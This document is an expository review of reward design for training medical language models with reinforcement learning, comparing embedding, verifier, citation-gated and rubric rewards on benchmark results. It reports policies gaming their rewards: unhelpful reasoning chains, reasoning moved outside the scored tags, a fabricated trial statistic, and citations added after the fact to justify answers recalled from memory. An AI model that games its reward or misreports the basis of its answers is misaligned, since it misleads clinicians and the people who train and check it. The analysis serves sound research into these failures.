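If the closest matches for three reference sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, a response with the right rating receives their mean, 0.7, and one with the wrong rating receives 0. Because the mean similarity is multiplied by correctness, a policy isn't rewarded for expert-sounding reasoning that ends in the wrong recommendation. The policy can also learn from a group in which every rating is right, because the similarities still differ.

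The formula has two weaknesses. Extra sentences never lower the score, because it counts only the best match to each reference sentence. A sentence such as "CT is safe in pregnancy" may also have an embedding close to that of its negation. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both of their reasoning rewards may miss logical errors.

The right rating was "usually not appropriate" in 64% of the cases, so the researchers reported F1 scores instead of accuracy. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of cases deserving the rating that it correctly identifies. Macro F1 gives the three ratings equal weight, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common ratings.

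| Reward | Studies in the prompt? | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Reasoning alignment (of 10) | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 33.5% | 37.1% | 5.64 | 1.0 |
| Answer only | Yes | 45.6% | 56.6% | 7.28 | 1.2 |
| Language-model grader | Yes | 52.7% | 65.6% | 7.57 | 1.8 |
| Embedding similarity × correctness | Yes | 51.6% | 65.6% | 7.67 | 1.3 |

The paper reports an 18-point gain in macro F1 for the embedding reward, but the gain is over a model whose prompt lacked summaries of the studies that the ACR cites. Adding the summaries accounts for 12 of the 18 points, and the reward for the other 6. The summaries also account for most of the gain in alignment, a language model's rating of the reasoning for clinical relevance and medical knowledge. Alignment rose by 1.64 points with the summaries and by at most 0.39 more with a reasoning reward. A second measure,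 which compares the medical terms in the policy's reasoning with those in the expert's, rose from 61.2% to about 65.5% with either reasoning reward. Since these rewards also favor resemblance to the expert, this increase doesn't show that the reasoning is sounder.

The two reasoning rewards performed about equally well, with no significant difference between their ratings, but the grader made training much slower because it had to read every answer. For the embedding version, the combined reward jumped after the first pass through the data and levelled off at about 1.4 out of 2. Tziakouri and Menolascina suggest the jump was an "aha moment" in which the model began to weigh risks against benefits. A reward curve can't show that, because the combined reward also rises when the model learns the format, gives the right rating more often or copies the style of the explanations.

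The advantage shrank on four conditions that were not in the training data. The embedding version had a macro F1 of 44.5% and the grader version 46.6%, compared with 40.5% for answer-only training with the same studies. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning to output only the rating had a macro F1 of 43.3% and the highest weighted F1, at 65.1%. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model without this training had the highest macro F1, at 51.7%.

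### Other ways to compare reasoning with a reference

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, found similarity to a reference less useful. They generated medical questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "this drug treats that disease", and tested several rewards alongside correctness. One reward measured how many words the policy's output shared with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked less well than their preferred method, and they concluded that it encouraged "aesthetic mimicry". Another reward scored the quality and length of the thinking, and the policy learned to exploit it by writing unhelpful chains of reasoning.

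Their best combination rewarded the right answer and the share of terms from the relevant path through the graph that appeared in the reasoning. The share of terms also measures resemblance to a reference, but in its facts rather than its prose. This combination can score a wrong answer above a right one, which the imaging adviser's multiplication prevents. A right answer earns 0.1, a wrong one loses 1, and naming every term on the path adds 1.5. Before a penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that names every term scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer that names none.

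Neither method checks the order of the steps. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about medical images, checks it with dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences without reordering them. A policy that reaches the right diagnosis by a different valid route would still lose credit. *RSIMed* (2026) gives similarity much less influence. Out of a maximum reward of 1, embedding similarity between the final answer and the reference is worth 0.05, a judge's grade for the reasoning is worth 0.15, and putting the answer in a box is worth 0.20.

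### MedCalc-R1: checking the formula

MedCalc-R1 checks the choice of formula, the step that went wrong in the coherent argument about the woman's kidneys. The policy must write out its formula before it reasons, and a frozen 14-billion-parameter verifier model judges whether the formula is valid for the case. The knowledge reward, as Wang and colleagues call it, is +1 if the verifier accepts the formula and −1 if it doesn't.

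The reward for the final number has two parts:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = R_{\text{hard}} + e^{-|v - v^*|}$$

Here *v* is the policy's answer and *v*\* is the reference. The hard part is +2 if the answer is within the accepted range and −3 if it is outside. The soft part rises smoothly to 1 as the answer approaches the reference. Both parts are fixed rules, although Wang and colleagues call the combination "hybrid". The total reward also includes the knowledge reward, so it mixes rules with a model's judgement.

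For the woman with kidney disease, the benchmark accepts answers from 9.52 to 10.52. The table leaves out the reward for format.

| Answer | Knowledge | Hard | Soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right formula, 10.0 | +1 | +2 | 0.98 | 3.98 |
| Right formula, slightly inaccurate, 10.4 | +1 | +2 | 0.68 | 3.68 |
| Right formula, wrong weight, 12.76 | +1 | −3 | 0.06 | −1.94 |
| Formula without the 0.85, 11.79 | −1 | −3 | 0.17 | −3.83 |

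A reward based only on the number would be higher for the answer with the wrong formula, whose result is closer to 10.0, than for the one with the wrong weight. The knowledge reward reverses that order. This matters most when all the answers in a group are wrong, because GRPO then reinforces the highest-scoring of them.

Oddly, the soft part of the reward depends on units. If the true value is 200, an answer of 205 is within the accepted 5% but earns a soft reward of less than 0.01. If the true value is 0.5, an answer of 1.0 is twice the true value but earns 0.61.

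Wang and colleagues trained the policy on MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient notes with questions about medical formulas and risk scores. Supervised fine-tuning raised a 3B model's accuracy from 12.5% to 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with the full reward raised it to 51.3%. They then removed each part of the reward. Equation tasks, such as calculating creatinine clearance, require a formula, while rule-based tasks require adding up points for a risk score or applying diagnostic criteria.

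| Reward | Equation tasks | Rule-based tasks | All tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 60.12% | 35.96% | 51.34% | |
| Without the knowledge reward | 53.52% | 35.17% | 46.85% | 4.49 |
| Without the hybrid reward | 54.87% | 31.23% | 46.28% | 5.06 |
| Without either | 43.02% | 33.60% | 39.60% | 11.74 |

Across all tasks, the knowledge reward alone did 6.7 points better than neither reward, although the paper states that it did worse. The results show this only for the rule-based tasks, where accuracy was 31.23% with the knowledge reward alone and 33.60% with neither. That is a difference of nine answers on the 381 rule-based test questions, which could easily be chance.

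The results only partly support the claim that the two rewards reinforce each other. Used separately, they added 6.7 and 7.3 points, or 14 in total, but together they added only 11.7. On equation tasks, their gains partly overlapped. The combination exceeded the sum of the separate effects only on rule-based tasks, where those separate effects were small.

Partial credit slightly lowered accuracy in the hospital billing experiments, but it seems to have helped here. In a separate test on numerical questions, Wang and colleagues varied how far an answer could be from the reference and still count as right. Accuracy stayed between 22% and 26% for tolerances from 0.001 to 10, and reached 37.9% with the hybrid reward. One likely reason is that a wrong number scores at most −2, while any number in the accepted range scores at least +2. The billing rewards left a much smaller gap between partly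 and fully correct codes.

A larger verifier model did not always help. Replacing a 7B verifier with the 14B one raised accuracy on equation tasks by 12.45 points, but a 32B verifier lowered it again. Wang and colleagues think the 32B model was too strict, so the policy earned too few rewards to learn from.

The policy also improved more at using formulas than at recalling them. According to GPT-4o, the share of correct formulas rose from 53.9% after fine-tuning to 57.9% after reinforcement learning, while final-answer accuracy rose by almost 11 points.

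### Problems with the calculation benchmark

Doctors normally look these formulas up. When Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the formula or scoring rules in the prompt, the accuracy of one general model rose from 51.9% to 81.5% without any training. Giving a model a calculator or a longer prompt may therefore be simpler than rewarding it for recalling formulas.

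Many of the reference answers are also wrong. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the test answers are mistaken or impossible to compute from the patient's notes. For the original answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts and scripts calculated the scores. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the scripts. One was a misspelled variable name that removed the points for liver disease from a score of a patient's other illnesses. If a policy counted those points correctly, its answer would fall outside the accepted range and it would lose 3 points of reward.

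Ye and colleagues recalculated the answers with a newer model, then trained one policy on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones. The policy trained on the recalculated answers was 13.5 points more accurate on cases that physicians had worked out themselves. MedCalc-R1 gained less from its two rewards together, 11.7 points, although the experiments used different models and test cases. The soft part of MedCalc-R1's reward may make label errors more harmful because it draws the policy towards the exact reference number.

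### Which rewards measure coherence

None of the three systems fully measures coherence. The imaging adviser's language-model grader comes closest because it scores logical consistency, but it combines that with resemblance to the ACR's reasoning in a single score. The embedding version measures resemblance and correctness. MedCalc-R1 compares the formula and the number with references but doesn't check the steps between them. Clinical-R1 doesn't compare its reasoning with a reference, but its rules can't check whether a conclusion follows from that reasoning.

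MedCalc-R1's answer for the woman with kidney disease gives her body mass index as 18.7, although her height and weight make it 18.5, the usual threshold for being underweight. The error didn't affect the final answer, so no part of the reward could detect it.

*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes an explicit score for logical coherence. A program converts a reference explanation into a chain of linked facts and looks for the same links in the policy's reasoning. The score is the share of reference links that appear in the policy's largest unbroken chain. If the reference has four links in a row and the policy includes all but the third, it earns 0.75 for the links it found but only 0.5 for coherence. This penalizes gaps in the argument, but a coherent argument that uses different facts from the reference would also score close to zero. Reinforcement learning with this score, two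 related ones, and rewards for accuracy and format raised the 8B model's accuracy from 72.0% to 75.4% on MedQA and from 28.7% to 31.6% on open-ended cases.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) needs no reference at training time. Its reward model scores the coherence, logical structure and clinical soundness of the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. The model receives only the reasoning, so it can check whether the steps are consistent but not whether the answer follows from them. Because all three qualities share a single score, fluent, well-organised reasoning can also offset a medical error.

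A separate reward for reasoning may not always be necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify diseases from radiology reports. They first fine-tuned the models on disease labels, which can make reasoning worse, and then used GRPO. The reasoning became more complete, although GRPO rewarded only accuracy and format. In this task the evidence is in the report, so citing the relevant findings probably helps the model choose the right label. The incentive to cite evidence is weaker for an exam question with four options.

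## MedAgent-R1: credit for a correct answer only when the evidence supports it

A model that searches the medical literature before answering can cite a source for each claim, and its reward can depend on whether the source supports the claim. *MedAgent-R1*, which researchers at Tsinghua University and DP Technology published in August 2026, compares a policy rewarded for any correct answer with one rewarded for a correct answer only when the cited evidence supports it.

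One of the study's cases asks which drug treatment to start for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. The policy trained on answers alone ran one search, found a guideline and gave the correct answer, metformin with empagliflozin. It added that empagliflozin's main trial had shown a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial actually showed a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The policy had never retrieved the trial and gave no citation for the number. A binary correctness reward gives this response full marks, although a doctor who believed it would expect nearly three times the real reduction in major cardiovascular events.

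### Searching, citing and answering

The policy alternates between writing a thought and running a search. It can search clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of linked medical facts, and more than 36 million research abstracts. Software numbers each result. After about three searches on average, the policy writes an evidence summary and then its answer. Every sentence in the summary must cite at least one numbered result.

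The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, on 38,000 worked examples that GPT-4o planned and a 72-billion-parameter model carried out searches for. They kept only examples with correct answers and claims that were, on average, well supported. The other two versions started from the first and were trained further with GRPO on 12,000 separate questions, with eight responses to each. One was trained with a reward for correct answers alone and the other with the gated reward.

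### The gated reward

The gate relies on an entailment model, a small network that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. For each claim in the evidence summary, it reads the results that the claim cites, one at a time, and the highest probability becomes the claim's support score. A claim without a citation scores 0. The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{accuracy}} \times [\,r_{\text{grounding}} > 0\,] + 0.2\,r_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{grounding}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

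- *r*_accuracy is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.
- *r*_grounding is the average support score if every claim scores above 0.7. If any claim falls short, it is −0.5.
- *r*_validity is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query.
- *r*_concise is minus the number of searches divided by eight, down to a minimum of −1. It discourages the policy from piling up results and citing many of them in the hope that one supports the claim.

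The threshold applies to each claim, so good citations can't make up for an invented fact. Support scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 average 0.8, but the response still gets −0.5 for grounding.

The table shows the totals when every search is relevant and supported responses have an average support score of 0.9. It leaves out the small penalty for searches.

| Response | Without the gate | With the gate |
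|---|---|---|
| Correct, all claims supported | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Wrong, all claims supported | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, at least one claim unsupported | −0.05 | −0.05 |

An unsupported claim lowers the grounding term from +0.45 to −0.25, a loss of 0.70. Without the gate, the full point for a correct answer outweighs that loss, so a correct but unsupported response scores higher than a wrong but supported one. The gate gives the point only when all of the response's claims have support, so the wrong but supported response scores higher.

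Suppose a group of eight contains two responses that are correct and supported, four that are correct but unsupported, and two that are wrong but supported. Without the gate, their advantages are +1.63, −0.27 and −1.09. With it, they are +1.58, −0.86 and +0.14. The gate penalizes the correct but unsupported responses about three times as much, but it also makes the two wrong answers slightly more likely. Wrong answers are reinforced more strongly if no response is both correct and supported. With six correct but unsupported responses and two wrong but supported ones, the wrong ones get +1.73 with the gate and −1.73 without it.

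The gate favours a well-cited wrong answer over a correct answer with an invented justification, which is a clinical judgement. The risk of reinforcing wrong answers is smaller when the policy can already produce supported responses, which is one purpose of the supervised stage. After that stage, 16.5% of claims were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 58% of responses with three claims would be fully supported, so most groups would contain several responses that pass the gate.

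### Accuracy rose while support fell

The researchers measured accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a broad exam set. For 800 of these questions, three physicians listed the claims that a good evidence summary should contain. Evidence completeness measures the overlap with their lists. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and the policy had not trained on GPT-5.5's scores.

| Measure | Supervised only | Answer-only reward | Gated reward |
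|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Unsupported claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Evidence completeness (of 100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| HealthBench safety (of 100) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Answer-only training raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. According to the researchers, the policy can answer many exam questions from memory and then write a justification that looks as if it came from the search. The gated version kept the gain in accuracy and made far fewer unsupported claims than the supervised model. The pattern was almost the same with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of unsupported claims was 15.2% for the supervised model, 30.5% with answer-only training and 4.3% with the gated version. GPT-4o, with the same search tools, reached 84.3% accuracy, much higher than the gated 7B model, but 8.8% of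 its claims were unsupported.

The researchers call unsupported claims "fabricated", but these include claims with no citation as well as claims whose citation doesn't support them, and either kind may be true. A missing citation is easier for a reader to notice than a misleading one. Across all the models in the study, between 2% and 28% of claims had no citation, so missing citations may account for much of the 31.8%.

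Misleading citations were common too. Two physicians checked 300 claims that had citations, half from each reinforcement-learning version. They found 29.9% of the answer-only version's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated version's. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so these figures confirm a large difference but probably overstate the rates among all cited claims.

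Answer-only training raised accuracy in the health conversations by 9.5 points but safety in the same conversations by only 0.8, which could easily be chance. The gated reward added 13.2 points for safety. GPT-5.5 assigned these scores using the team's own rubric on 1,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, so they aren't comparable with published HealthBench results. A judge model may also give higher scores to cautious wording and visible sources even when the advice is no safer.

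### An average that hid the damage

GPT-5.5 also scored each response from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Quality | Supervised only | Answer-only reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
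| **Average** | **3.42** | **3.65** | **4.38** |

Answer-only training raised correctness, relevance and consistency by a total of 1.68 points but lowered the other two scores by a total of 0.53. A developer who tracked only the average would have concluded that the model had improved. Consistency rose the most, so the explanations became more coherent as their factual support got worse. A reward for coherence could therefore have failed to penalize the weaker support.

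### How much the gate adds

The researchers retrained the model without parts of the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Grounding score but no gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Neither grounding score nor gate | 74.8% | 28.5% |

The grounding score accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement and the gate for the rest. Even without the gate, a correct response receives a reward of 1.65 with full support and 0.95 without it, so the reward already favors proper citation. The gate matters most when a correct answer is easier to produce than a supported one.

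The gate also seems to need a substantial weight on the grounding score. With the gate and a grounding weight of 0.1, evidence completeness was 65.3, compared with 74.2 for a weight of 0.5 and no gate. Raising the weight to 1.0 brought completeness to 86.2, but the policy hedged more and its accuracy fell by about a point. The other two terms mattered less. Removing the validity score lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and removing the search penalty raised unsupported claims to 5.8%.

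Even without a gate, a large enough weight on evidence can place a supported wrong answer above an unsupported correct one. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from intensive-care records, with up to one point for format, one for correctness and two for support from the record. A wrong diagnosis with full support can earn 3 points, while a correct one that the record contradicts earns about 2. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The baseline is the untrained model, so the correctness reward may also have contributed.

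Another alternative is to score each step. In basic GRPO, one unsupported claim lowers the advantage of the whole response, including its well-supported sentences. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check each thought and search against up to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the policy assessed a result before using it. The training then compared each step with others taken at a similar point. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven medical tests, compared with 56.5% when trained with an answer-only reward. Applying the process score to the whole response instead gave 56.8%, so most of the gain came from assigning credit to individual steps.

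The timing of an evidence reward may matter too. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a search model on general-knowledge questions and gave it a small extra reward for reasoning that used the retrieved text.

| Training | Answers correct | Reasoning that used the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Evidence reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
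| Evidence reward after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The researchers describe the version with the early reward as a case of reward hacking. But it matched the answer-only model's accuracy and used the evidence most often, so the result looks more like a trade-off. The gated medical policy had a much larger evidence reward from the first step of reinforcement learning but lost no accuracy, perhaps because its supervised examples had already taught it to cite.

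### What the entailment check misses

The entailment model misses some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones. On 200 labelled pairs of claims and evidence, it flagged 84% of the unsupported claims. At that rate, a response with a single invented claim would pass about 16% of the time. About one in eight of the claims it flagged was supported, and a false alarm like this cuts the reward for a correct, supported response from 1.65 to −0.05.

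The check also penalises some sound reasoning. It compares a claim with one search result at a time, so a claim that combines two sources can fail even if each source supports its part. Inferences about a particular patient are even harder to check. If a drug label advises against use when kidney function is below 30, a doctor will conclude that a patient at 72 needs no dose change, although the label doesn't mention 72. Physicians and GPT-5.5 disagreed about support mostly in cases like this, accepting 82% and 68% of such inferences respectively. A strict check could teach a policy to restate its sources instead of applying them, but the researchers found only a small increase in wording shared with the sources, and 78% of the 50 responses they read combined several passages.

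Another gap is that the reward checks only the evidence summary. Med-RLVR's policy learned to move its reasoning outside the tags, and MedAgent-R1's policy could move an invented figure into its thoughts or final answer. The measure of unsupported claims would miss this because it also covers only the summary. The higher scores for factual support and overclaiming suggest that this did not happen on a large scale.

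*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The sources exist because they come from search results, and the entailment model checks support. The reward does not check adequacy, so a claim that accurately reports an outdated guideline or a weak study passes.

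The researchers did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters. They suspect that the problem is worst when a model can already answer correctly without the evidence. If so, answer-only training may affect the citations of larger models even more, since they have more medical knowledge.

### Citing evidence and using it

A citation can support a claim that the policy didn't use in making its decision. For example, the policy might choose empagliflozin from memory, then search for a trial that agrees and cite it accurately, and it would earn the full reward. *MedAgent-R1* acknowledges that its reward can enforce that citations support the policy's claims, but not that the policy used those claims to decide.

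They did test whether the answers depended on the search results as a whole, by replacing them with results for unrelated questions.

| Version | Accuracy with its own results | Accuracy with irrelevant results | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 61.3% | −8.4 |
| Answer-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | −5.2 |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | −16.6 |

The answer-only version's accuracy barely depended on the evidence, while the gated version's depended on it heavily. The exact changes in accuracy are uncertain, because the first column matches the averages on the full tests and the second appears to come from the sample of 800 questions. But the difference between the two versions is too large to be explained by this mismatch. When the search results were useless, the gated version was 11 points less accurate than the answer-only version. A hospital with a poor search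 system might therefore get better answers from the answer-only version, even though its citations are worse.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested individual citations by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. Models switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set of web pages.

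Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search models that other teams had trained from the same 7B Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on correct answers. The trained models' rates stayed within 5 points of the original model's. The only statistically significant change was on the web pages, where one model's rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.9% for the original. Answer-focused rewards therefore didn't improve citations here, but in most cases they didn't clearly worsen them either, unlike answer-only training in the medical study. The two experiments measure different things, and Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, whereas the medical policy ran its own searches. A switched citation is also not always a fault, because the altered passage does contain the words.

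### Causal importance and sufficiency

The same doubt applies to the reasoning itself. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test on MedQA questions in which researchers blank out one reasoning step at a time and check whether the model changes its answer. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step corrected wrong answers about as often as it made correct answers wrong. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any one step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions. These tests may understate the role of reasoning, because a model can often fill in a missing step from the surrounding steps.

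*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, an April 2026 study led by Stanford researchers, avoids that problem by cutting the reasoning off instead of removing single steps. Its measure of causal importance compares the model's confidence in its final answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, *p*_k, with its confidence after all *T* tokens:

$$\text{Causal importance} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

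The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If a model is 95% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and its confidence doesn't change, causal importance is 0. If its confidence is 25% until the last step and then jumps to 95%, causal importance is about 0.42 (with logarithms to base 2). Reasoning that opens with the answer, as Med-RLVR's did, should score close to 0.

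Sufficiency measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a verifier model twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can be sufficient without being causally important, for example when the model writes a clear argument after choosing its answer. Vague notes that the model did rely on are causally important but not sufficient.

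The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short algorithms, and rewarded only its answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both were low after training, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about as accurate, so the reasoning had contributed little. On one puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

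The researchers found two ways to raise these scores. On eight tasks where both scores had been near zero, they fine-tuned the model on 512 reasoning passages from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.05 and less than 0.1 without the fine-tuning. The second way was to add either score to the reward, which raised that score, generally improved the other, and left accuracy about the same. A policy could inflate its sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies before scoring.

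Answer-only training does not always weaken reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, probably because the model could not solve the problems without working through them. None of these tasks is medical, but an exam question that a model can answer from memory is more like the puzzles that needed no reasoning than the hard mathematics. On such questions, rewarding only the answer does little to make the model use the reasoning it writes.

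## Baichuan-M2 and M3: rubrics, then a penalty for false claims

MedAgent-R1's reward can penalize unsupported claims but not omissions. An answer about chest pain could cite every source correctly and never tell the patient to call an ambulance. A rubric can cover both faults, because it lists what a good answer to a specific question should and shouldn't do. Baichuan, the company behind Baichuan-M1, relied heavily on rubrics to train its next medical model, M2. For M3 it added a penalty for false claims, because rubric training had encouraged M2 to include more details, some of which it made up.

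### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something harmful. A grader, usually a second language model, reads the answer and decides yes or no for each criterion. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of criterion *i*, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, compute the reward as

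$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Subtracting the sum of the negative weights raises the lowest possible score to 0, and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values makes the highest possible score 1. This puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale.

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes. He took sildenafil last night, and his brother has offered him nitroglycerin tablets. Together, the two drugs can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A rubric for this question might have four criteria:

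- The answer tells him to call an ambulance now (+10).
- It warns him not to combine the two drugs (+5).
- It tells him to sit down and rest while he waits (+3).
- It tells him to take the nitroglycerin (−7).

The sizes of the weights add up to 25, so the reward is the weighted sum plus 7, divided by 25.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, drug warning and rest | 18 | 1.00 |
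| Ambulance and rest | 13 | 0.80 |
| Ambulance and rest, but take the nitroglycerin | 6 | 0.52 |
| "Please see a doctor soon" | 0 | 0.28 |
| Take the nitroglycerin | −7 | 0.00 |

The third answer could kill him, but it scores almost twice as much as the vague fourth one. If these five answers formed a group, their mean would be 0.52, the same as the third answer's score, so GRPO would neither encourage nor discourage it. With a penalty of −10, the largest that Baichuan allows, the third answer would still outscore the fourth, 0.46 to 0.36. A gate like MedAgent-R1's could prevent this by withholding all other credit from an answer that gives the harmful advice.

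### Rubrics as Rewards

The general method comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They point out that a binary correctness reward is a rubric with one criterion.

Physicians' time is expensive, so the team had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, guided by a reference answer to each. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because a rapid full correction is risky. The rubric has separate criteria for the formula, the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and several other points. An answer of 780 units would get no credit for the dose but could still earn credit for the formula and for using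 the patient's data.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. They computed the reward either by adding up the grader's yes-or-no decisions on the rubric items with fixed weights, or by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best. On HealthBench, training on it gave a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a 1-to-10 score from a grader that had no rubric.

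A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the grader sees besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
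| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Access to a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer were at least as useful as those written by the physicians. GPT-4o mini graded both the training and test answers in the main experiments, so the policy may have partly learned what this grader accepts.

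The importance labels and the criteria for common mistakes made less difference than expected. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily predict which mistakes matter.

Wording may be another reason. The bicarbonate rubric gives a weight of −1 to the mistake to avoid, which is that the answer "does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. The fixed-weight version gives all criteria of this type +0.9, assuming they describe good behavior. A grader that took the wording literally would then reward an answer for leaving out the warning. The reward for an answer that recommended all 780 units could rise from 0.32 to 0.49.

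### Pass/fail or partial credit

A stricter rubric reward would give credit only to answers that meet every positive criterion and trigger no negative one. But if all the answers to a question fail, they get the same reward, so GRPO can't learn from that question.

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, measured how often this would happen. They rescored 6,000 answers from training on questions about the heart, six per prompt, under several reward rules. Only 21 answers passed in full, so pass/fail scoring gave the other 99.65% zero, including some that had earned about 90% of the positive points. At most 21 of the 1,000 groups of six answers would therefore have had any effect on training. Partial credit gave 62% of the answers a score above zero.

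The grader's instructions may have made these figures worse. The prompt labels each criterion the "correct answer", and the grader checks whether the response's final answer matches it. This method suits a question with one short answer but not a criterion such as "mentions warning signs". The mismatch could explain why 38% of the answers earned no positive points.

The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with two partial-credit rewards. The hybrid reward, as they call it, gives up to 15 points in proportion to the positive criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for harmful behavior and adds 5 for a perfect answer. An answer that met 17 of 18 equally weighted criteria, with no harmful behavior, would get 14.2 points out of 20, compared with zero under pass/fail. The other reward raises scores on questions with longer rubrics:

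$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

Here *ŝ* is the share of positive points earned minus half the share of negative points triggered, with a minimum of 0, and *n* is the number of criteria. Ahmadi and colleagues say the bonus in brackets leads to larger updates on hard questions. However, all six answers to a question have the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The two rewards performed almost identically.

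| Reward | Accuracy on 500 heart questions from HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 36.2% |
| Rubrics as Rewards, fixed weights | 39.6% |
| Rubrics as Rewards, single score | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Bonus for longer rubrics | 50.2% |

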